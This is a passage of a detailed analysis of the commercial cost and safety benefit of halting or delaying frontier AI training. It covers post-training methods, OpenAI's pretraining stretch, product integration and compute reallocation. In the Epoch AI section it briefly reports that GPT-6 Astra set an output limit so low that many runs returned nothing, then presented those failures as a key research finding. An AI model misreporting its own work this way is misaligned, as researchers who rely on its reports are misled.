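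Mowshowitz mainly blames weaker models (users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive). He also mentions Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable customers and a claimed summer dip in use. Blodget adds that Anthropic may have lacked the capacity to meet demand and that companies may have been moving some work to cheaper Chinese models.

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, because growth without the $600 million reduction would have been about 52%, still far below 144%. A summer lull could account for August, but Blodget would have expected a recovery in September. A capacity shortage is a better-supported explanation, because Anthropic spent $5 billion during the quarter on short-term compute that cost much more than its long-term supply. A company with idle chips is unlikely to have done that, though Anthropic may have wanted some of the capacity for research.

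Sales then picked up. Sacra estimates that they were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, 23% above July. The rise could reflect the end of a summer lull or the arrival of better models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, along with lower costs for some users and new privacy safeguards for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Because these changes overlapped, the figures can't show how much of the rise came from better models, the privacy safeguards or the season.

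The release also means that Anthropic had not stopped releasing products. The quarter suggests at most that a developer can fall behind for a few months and see its growth nearly stop without its sales falling. A developer that released nothing for a year would find it harder to maintain its sales.

### OpenAI's head start in 2023

OpenAI could more easily go without a larger model in 2023. That April, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 and released a cheaper version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November, so development had not halted. Still, its income grew quickly without a larger successor, and Menlo Ventures estimated that it ended the year with half of the enterprise market.

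No competitor sold a model comparable to GPT-4 until early 2024, when Google and Anthropic released models that broadly matched it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, before the success of ChatGPT led rivals to spend on the same scale. Competitors took only about three months to match GPT-5.

OpenAI's share fell once the others caught up. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo report in which it dropped from 50% to 34%, as some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by mid-2025 it was 25%. But OpenAI's revenue rose from $4 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investor a16z, also found that spending on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all grew strongly while OpenAI lost share to the other two. A company can lose half its share and still sell far more when the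 market is growing that fast. However, OpenAI kept releasing new models throughout, so its sales are a poor guide to how an unchanged model would have sold.

### Weeks and years

Six weeks is short compared with almost every figure here except Tunguz's 41 days, and Anthropic's newest models were only three weeks old when it announced its delay.

An example with invented figures shows how much the length of a halt matters. Adoption adds 8% to a developer's income each month. Customer departures and price cuts take away 2% in the first month, and this loss grows by 1.5 percentage points each month as rivals pull further ahead. Income peaks after four months at 16% above its starting level, returns to that level in the ninth month, and ends the year 25% below it. A six-week halt would end while income was still rising, though even then the developer might be earning less than it would have without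 the halt.

Real losses would be more uneven, because customers reconsider when a rival releases something better. If a rival did so every four months, a developer halted for a year would fall three releases behind. Makers of coding tools and other applications would probably be the first to move work to rivals, since many already use several suppliers. Anthropic is exposed to a few such large decisions because its five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

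## Improving models without a new pretraining run

A developer whose training is halted would lose fewer customers to rivals if it could keep improving its existing model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work of improving a model into three parts. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it draw on that knowledge, and a harness, the software around the model, lets it apply that knowledge to a task. A developer that has delayed only a pretraining run can still work on post-training and the harness.

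### Training an existing model further

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or faulty code with a set of tests. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one task and four pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts fail, or all pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. Engineers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

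Fine-tuning a model for one trade or customer takes much less compute than pretraining. An insurer might supply a few thousand past claims with its staff's decisions, and the developer could train the model to make similar decisions. The developer can adjust all the model's weights, or add a small set of new ones and train only those. The model gets better at insurance claims but may be no better at anything else.

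In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. The small model can be almost as good as the large one at a fraction of the cost, according to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*. A halted developer could use a distilled model to match a rival's price cut. But if it doesn't already have a suitable small model, it would have to pretrain one, which a ban on all pretraining would prevent.

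### Getting more from a model without retraining it

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can break a problem into parts, or correct a mistake and try again. A developer can let the model write 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, at about ten times the cost. This helps mainly with problems that take many steps, and only if earlier training has taught the model to use the extra tokens.

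Customers usually pay for the tokens a model uses to reason. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' growing use of tokens outweighed the drop in price per token. A developer can therefore earn more per task from longer reasoning, but each task also needs more chips.

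Another method is to sample many answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the developer also needs a way to recognise the right answer. For code, it can run tests. Without a checker, it can take the most common answer, but that fails if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time.

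Better tools and harnesses can also make a large difference without a new model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Better software probably adds less elsewhere, because few customers have a job as well defined as a benchmark.

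### Which kinds of halt leave these methods open

| Method | Training compute needed | While one pretraining run is delayed | While all capabilities research is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A great deal | Open | Closed |
| Fine-tuning for a trade or customer | Little | Open | Depends on the rule |
| Distillation into a cheaper model | Moderate | Open | Depends on the rule |
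| Longer reasoning | None, once the model can reason | Open | Open at existing settings |
| Sampling and choosing | None, unless the developer trains a grader | Open | Depends on the rule |
| Better tools and harnesses | None | Open | Depends on the rule |

A strict rule would prohibit most of the uncertain cases. The broad definition of capabilities research that Larsen and Dean propose would cover fine-tuning a model for a single insurer if the developer did the training. A rule that restricted only work that advances the frontier might allow that fine-tuning. It might also allow distillation, since the student model is usually weaker than its teacher.

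A developer can still use all six methods while withholding a finished model. It can also use them during a waiting period, except that it may not use its new model to help train a more capable one. If a government required all compute to serve outside customers, the developer could not train models, but a customer could still pay for longer reasoning or for a hundred attempts at the same problem.

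### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare, because one method may raise a coding score while another makes a model better at arithmetic. Compute-equivalent gain puts them on a common scale by expressing each one as the multiple of pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement. If *f*(*C*) is the score of a model pretrained with compute *C*, and an improved version scores *s*, the gain is the number *k* for which *f*(*kC*) = *s*. A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times the compute to reach that score by pretraining alone.

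Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of methods for models that are long obsolete. In one case, Toolformer, researchers at Meta fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion weights, to use a calculator and other tools. GPT-J's score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 14% on the same problems.

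Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, while GPT-J had 6 billion weights and about 400 billion tokens, so GPT-3 used about 22 times as much compute. It still scored lower than Toolformer, so the compute-equivalent gain on these problems was more than 20. GPT-3 scored higher on general-knowledge questions, so the gain there was smaller. Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5 on the benchmarks where researchers had tried them, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

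Much of the newer evidence is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a clean example because it built several models on one pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. R1, which added reinforcement learning for reasoning, scored 140 a month later, and an updated R1 reached 142 in May 2025. The best models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the 9 points DeepSeek gained from further training in five months equaled about a year and a half of progress at that pace.

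The industry's best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these changes could have contributed to the acceleration, but developers were also spending more on everything else.

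Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a developer could improve its models without better pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so it indicates how good the pretraining was. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose over time 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

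If the same proportion held for a company like Anthropic while its rivals gained 14 points a year, the company would gain about 7 points in a year without a better base model and fall about six months behind (three to eight months across Ivanov's interval). In six weeks it would fall less than one point behind, which is within the index's margin of error.

Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models, especially if a limit on pretraining led developers to put all their effort into other methods. The true figure could therefore be higher. But makers of open models can learn from competitors with better base models, for example by training on those models' answers. A developer that stopped while its rivals kept their methods secret would have less to copy.

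### OpenAI after GPT-4o

By many accounts, OpenAI released no model from a new full-scale pretraining run for well over a year after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. In that time it introduced reasoning models, and its annual revenue more than tripled.

| OpenAI model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
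| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 |

Until recently, outsiders had only indirect evidence of which base each OpenAI model uses, because OpenAI doesn't disclose it. The AI Futures Project explains that they guess from two clues. Models with different knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends) are unlikely to share a base, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. These clues can't distinguish a wholly new base from an old one given some extra training on recent data.

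OpenAI then published better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token, so a lower number means better prediction. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the figures show little difference among the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of nearly three years, except for GPT-4.5.

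The loss figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for that, comparisons across the change are unreliable, though those between GPT-4o and later models are less affected. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although o3 scored about 20 points higher on capability. He attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

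GPT-4.5 is an exception to the usual account. OpenAI did pretrain this larger model and sold it from February 2025, but at a high price, and withdrew it from its developer interface that summer. GPT-4.5 scored 9 points above GPT-4o but 5 below o1, which had come out two months earlier. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that no larger pretraining run became the basis of OpenAI's main products.

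The stretch probably ended in early 2026. Mowshowitz thinks pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, released in February. The LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) dates the change to about March, with a model codenamed Spud. Some outside observers think GPT-5.2 already had a new base in December 2025, but by OpenAI's own figures that base was hardly better. If the stretch ended in February, it lasted 21 months.

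A developer can go nearly two years without a much better base model and still improve its models and greatly increase its sales, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI was not under a halt, so it could keep trying to pretrain larger models, run any experiment it liked and buy more chips. Its situation resembled a long delay of one pretraining run far more than a stop on all capabilities research.

OpenAI was also first to sell a new kind of improvement, and a developer that halted now might find no equivalent. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that progress on the index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have sped up later because it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. If so, both companies have already made the change that kept OpenAI improving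 through its stretch, though both have kept the faster pace since.

### The limits of an ageing base

OpenAI's scores suggest diminishing returns. They rose by 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, then by less than 11 in the following year, to GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs more than the last. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase costs very little. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings its cost to that of ten pretraining runs.

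The base model also limits what later training can achieve. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successful attempts, so it can't start on a task that the model never solves. Pachocki argues that the various techniques applied to models mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. One would expect this view from someone who proposes pretraining loss as the industry's measure of progress, but reinforcement learning's need for occasional success gives it some support.

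Meanwhile, rivals' base models may be improving much faster than they used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's measurements. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one. On this measure, a developer that made no progress in pretraining would now fall as far behind in six weeks as it used to in ten months.

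This would make a halt much more expensive if the new rate lasts and leads to better products, but it is doubtful that it does lead to better products. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's index score rose by about 13 points a year, compared with 11 the year before, and the difference is within the margin of error. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that may explain this, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a better base might bring less benefit when the model makes poor use of long reasoning.

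The new rate may not last either. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a larger stock of chips all at once. If so, the steep fall in loss came from OpenAI catching up. gw doesn't insist on this, but thinks METR should have included it as a possible explanation.

### How much time a halt gains

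The AI Futures Project's estimates can be used to test the safety objection that a halt gains little time if the developer keeps improving its models.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
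| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

The figures in the first three rows are medians from Lifland. The figure for the cap is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean. The figures differ because the measures take away different things. Larsen and Dean argue that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input (such as training compute, compute for experiments, or human and automated labour) or make developers use those inputs less efficiently.

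Delaying a pretraining run removes one input for six weeks, but researchers can use the freed compute for experiments that improve the later run. Lifland's median estimate is that continued research makes up for about 95% of that delay. A waiting period reduces the quality of automated labour each time a better model appears, and the lost time adds up across models. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap would cut capabilities research from 64% of compute to less than a quarter of that amount while it lasted.

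Anthropic expects its continuing research to make up for far less of the delay than Lifland expects it to. They could be measuring delays to different systems. A model that starts pretraining six weeks late may reach customers nearly six weeks late, while the far more capable system that Lifland worries about, which is several models away, may arrive almost when it would have without the halt. In that case, the developer would lose sales and the public would gain hardly any time before that system arrives.

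The safety objection looks right for a delayed pretraining run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would still let developers improve models that way. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that developers would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

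But a longer delay in dangerous capabilities does not always mean a larger commercial loss for the developer. A company under a 14-day waiting period can sell each new model from the first day, yet Lifland estimates that following the rule for every new model would gain several times as much time as the six-week delay. A single 14-day wait would gain much less. The cap also gains time by moving compute from research to uses that can include serving paying customers.

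These numbers all come from one small group that favours stricter limits, and they rest on the group's own model of how AI speeds up AI research. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. He says the distributions behind the medians are wide, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

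The group is also undecided about which measure is best. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say their view may change. Ideally, they would combine the immediate slowdown from a cap with the longer-term benefits of a waiting period.

Other assumptions would give different delays. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In that model, better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. The model assumes that automated researchers could not make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. Automated research plays a much larger part in the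 AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The time gained by delaying pretraining also depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many algorithmic improvements appear only at larger training scales. If so, researchers without large runs would learn less from their smaller experiments, and a delay would gain more than a few days. As evidence against this, Davidson cites METR, which foresees no such bottleneck.

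### Data made during a halt

A developer may be able to use a halt to prepare for later training. Running a finished model involves no training, so the developer can have it attempt hard tasks many times and use a grader to select the successful attempts. When training resumes, the developer can train the next model to imitate these solutions, which is quicker than having it discover them by trial and error.

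Suppose training a new version normally takes ten weeks, four of them spent generating and checking worked solutions. A six-week halt would delay the new version by six weeks if all work stopped. If the developer generated and checked the solutions during the halt, six weeks of work would remain after it, and the new version would be two weeks late.

Stored tasks, simulated workplaces, programs that grade answers, and better selections of pretraining text stay useful longer than recordings of a model's attempts. Reinforcement learning usually works best on the current model's own attempts, so recordings from an old model serve mainly as examples to imitate, and they lose value once a newer model can do better.

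Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public data and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, efficiency improved by nearly 90% a year, or about 8% in six weeks. The experiments were much smaller than commercial training runs, but they suggest that a data team could do useful work during a delay even if no large run was under way.

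Preparation matters more when a halt is long and ends suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. Stored data helps them catch up. OpenAI may be a recent example of rapid progress after a delay. If gw is right, the company waited two years to use its research in a successful large run, then went from Spud to GPT-6.2 in five or six months.

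A rule can restrict much of this preparation by regulating how developers produce and use data. Larsen and Dean count generating and filtering data as capabilities research, even without training. They propose that developers disclose how much of the compute that serves customers also produces text for later training. In their example, it is 2 of the 19 percentage points of compute that serve customers. The AI Futures Project would rely partly on whistleblowers and auditors inside each company to check that developers do not train on customers' data. But a limit on compute would not stop engineers from writing new tasks and grading programs by hand, because that work uses almost no chips.

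## Building products and agents on the models at hand

A developer can also earn more from an unchanged model by building what customers need to use it. This matters most under the stricter kinds of halt, which forbid further training but may allow product work. Engineers can supply the software and procedures customers lack during a halt, but customers whose work is beyond today's models have to wait for a better one.

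### Why customers get less than a model can do

An insurance clerk who settles claims for damaged cars, for example, can ask a model in a chat window to read a policy and a repair estimate and judge whether the policy covers the damage. This is the hardest part of the job, but the model saves the clerk only a few minutes, because the clerk still has to find the two documents in separate systems, paste them in, copy the answer out, look for earlier claims, write to the customer and release the payment.

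The insurer can save more only if somebody connects the model to its records. Each connection needs permissions, so the model can open this clerk's car claims but not another department's medical files. The insurer also needs an audit trail, a log of what the model read, changed and recommended, in case a customer or regulator asks why it refused a claim. This work requires little AI, but the insurer's security staff may reject the product if it isn't done.

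An agent can then complete the whole task. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for jobs such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only 60% of the time. Product engineers can reduce the damage without a better model, for example by having ordinary software check the sums, or by making the agent wait for a clerk's approval before it pays anyone.

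The clerks also need training, mainly to recognize the cases the agent handles badly, and their managers must decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Some developers place their own engineers with large customers to build the connections and watch where the agent fails.

### From contract to revenue

This invented example shows why such work pays slowly. An insurer with 40,000 claims a month agrees to pay $1.50 for the model's work on each claim. Half of that covers the developer's compute. The developer also sends two engineers for the first six months, each costing $30,000 a month.

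| Months after signing | What happens | Claims handled per month | Developer's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Lawyers and security staff review the product while engineers connect it to the claims system | None | $0 |
| 4–6 | Clerks run a pilot and check every answer | 2,000 | $3,000 |
| 7–9 | The insurer trains its staff, one office at a time | 20,000 on average | $30,000 |
| 10 onwards | Every office uses the agent | 40,000 | $60,000 |

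In the first year the developer takes in $279,000, keeps about $140,000 after paying for compute, and spends $360,000 on engineers. It recovers the cost of the engineers in the twentieth month. After that the insurer brings in $360,000 a year in gross profit for as long as it remains a customer.

If the insurer signed on the first day of a six-week halt, its lawyers would still be reviewing the contract terms when the halt ended. In a year-long halt, the developer would have time to earn revenue from the deal but not to recover its cost. Products that people already use can bring in revenue much sooner. Most customers can adopt a new coding agent feature without another legal review, and where they pay by the token, extra use brings in money immediately.

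### Room for growth with today's models

Tully reported that the number of Anthropic customers spending over $100,000 a year rose twelvefold, to 11,900. This suggests that many companies had moved past the pilot stage and that others could follow. But the count includes existing customers whose spending grew, and an unknown part of the rise came from better models. The threshold is also low for a company of Anthropic's size. If each of the 11,900 customers spent exactly $100,000, they would bring in about $1.2 billion a year, while Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year.

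In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general argument for unused room. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit much sooner unless somebody also finds a faster way to test drugs. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that use lags furthest behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. In one of its examples, a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic performed far worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests.

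In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) describes more mundane obstacles inside companies: approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks, some of which exist for good reasons and others out of habit. Neely advises organisations for a living and offers no data, but the list fits Amodei's account of why large companies are slow to adopt coding tools.

Kapoor and his co-authors write about society, and their argument helps a halted developer less than it first appears to. If customers' own procedures determine how fast they adopt AI, income from existing models should keep growing during a halt, but it would have grown without one too. A developer also can't do much about another company's procurement rules by sending more engineers. When customers adopt slowly, the developer therefore has more income still to come from existing models, but product work can make up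 for less of what the halt takes away.

There is better evidence that many customers don't need the newest model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2 will be no better than Opus 5.5 in any way that matters, and he still uses Opus by default. He reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume work such as sorting messages. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify that price. For those tasks, a customer would probably gain more from a better product than from a better model.

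### Work that needs a better model

Agents can't do other work until a new model arrives. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, such as an advertising video, a floor plan or a 3D model of a ring. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder, the index's 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

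The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the two models in everyday use, but he takes this result as proof that Fable 5.2 can do important work that was previously impossible.

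Better software around the models accounts for part of the rise. For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its maker's own coding agent, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work, as a demanding client would, until the first had fixed it. But the choice of model also made a large difference. Opus 4.8 had the same software as Fable 5 and scored 8.3%, about half as much, although Fable 5 had a larger budget ($150 a project instead of $50) because its tokens cost more.

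Whether a higher score opens a market depends on what the buyer pays for failures. If an attempt costs *c* to run and *r* to check, and a share *p* of attempts are good enough, the average cost of one acceptable result is

(*c* + *r*) / *p*.

As a rough illustration, if an attempt costs $150 with Fable 5.2 and $50 with Opus 5.5, the amounts budgeted for their predecessors, and a person's time to check each attempt costs $100, then an acceptable result costs about $1,580 from Fable 5, $710 from Opus 5.5 and $610 from Fable 5.2. Only Fable 5.2, the newest model, comes close to the freelancers' average price of $600, so it is roughly at the point where a buyer might consider it.

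Product work can also lower the cost of an acceptable result. If engineers halved the cost of checking, an acceptable result from Opus 5.5 would cost about $480, less than one from Fable 5.2 without the cheaper checks. A developer could therefore serve part of this market during a halt with the model it already had. It could not serve all of it, because cheaper checking doesn't improve a bad video, and the buyer would still need a freelancer for the nearly 80% of projects that Opus 5.5 gets wrong.

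Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge the results and tuned it on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A reviewer had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice. Today's agents, including the automated judge, are weak at operating the software needed to do this.

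Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

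They count 65% as a failure, since an employee would have to find and correct every remaining mistake. A hurried reader could miss some of these mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could return no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, one upgrade raised Anthropic's score by 17 points in about ten weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, so a new model doesn't always bring such a gain.

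These tests measure whether a model can replace an employee. A product can meet a lower standard, since a customer may pay for a draft that needs an hour of correction. Still, passing the test changes what a customer will do with a model. Once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work.

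The best-paying customers may also be the ones who most need better models. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where frontier intelligence earns a high return, such as chip design, finance and law, rather than from the economy as a whole. When their benchmark of such work launched in November, the best model scored 12%. They deliberately chose hard and valuable fields and left out government, property and insurance, so the low score is little guide to how well models can handle the insurer's claims. But if they are right about where the revenue will come from, a halt would delay the developer's entry into its most profitable markets, and product work would mostly add income from less profitable ones.

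### How much product work counts as an offset

A halted developer's product teams would have been working anyway, so only the extra product work done with staff and compute freed from training offsets the losses from the halt.

In the insurer's case, if two engineers released from a training team help finish the connections two months early, all the later stages also happen two months earlier. The developer then gains two months of full revenue, or $60,000 after compute. Only that $60,000 counts as the offset, not the $720,000 a year that the insurer eventually pays. The offset may be zero if the insurer's lawyers need three months regardless of how many engineers are available. Customers can also hire other people for this work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. If a freelancer would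 have finished an integration on time anyway, the halt produces no gain on that project.

A developer would need nearly 1,700 such customers, at $60,000 each, to recover $100 million. It would do better to put staff freed by the halt on products that many customers share. For instance, engineers who connect an agent to a widely used claims system have done much of the work for every insurer that uses that system.

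Researchers may not be suited to either job. A pretraining specialist knows how to select data and keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing, while the insurer needs someone who understands its old software and can talk to its claims managers. Newcomers also take up the time of the product engineers who teach them, and in a six-week halt they might leave before they had done enough work to make up for it. Engineers who make inference faster or design tests of model behaviour would probably adapt more quickly, because products need both skills.

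Anthropic has not tried to offset the cost of the halt this way. It moved the staff it freed up to safety and security work, and its summer measures stopped work on new product features, which probably cost it some product income.

The compute freed by the halt makes little difference to product development. The developer could test its agent on 10,000 of the insurer's past claims for $7,500, which is small compared with the cost of the engineers. Coding agents can use more compute, but the chips will mostly be needed later, when customers start running the products.

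The benefit of product work can outlast the halt. Once the insurer has connected its records and trained its clerks, the developer can start earning money there from its next model almost immediately. But software written to make up for a model's weaknesses loses its value when any company releases a model without them. If the connections also work with other suppliers' models, the insurer can switch suppliers without rebuilding the connections.

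## Serving more customers or leasing out the freed compute

Product work uses few chips, so a developer whose training is halted still has to decide what to do with most of the freed compute. It can run its existing models for more customers or rent the chips to another company. Its earnings from either depend first on how many chips the halt frees.

### How much compute a halt frees

Delaying one pretraining run frees far less compute than stopping capabilities research. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers try a new method on many small models before using it on a large one, and much of what they try never reaches a product. The proportions may have changed since 2024, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning.

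Suppose a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and a quarter of that goes to final training runs. Over a year, a narrow halt that stops only the final runs would free 16% of its compute, while stopping all capabilities research would free 64%. Each run lasts a few weeks or months, so final runs take a larger share of compute during that time. Under a narrow halt, the developer may have less than 16% to sell, because its researchers can use the idle chips for experiments.

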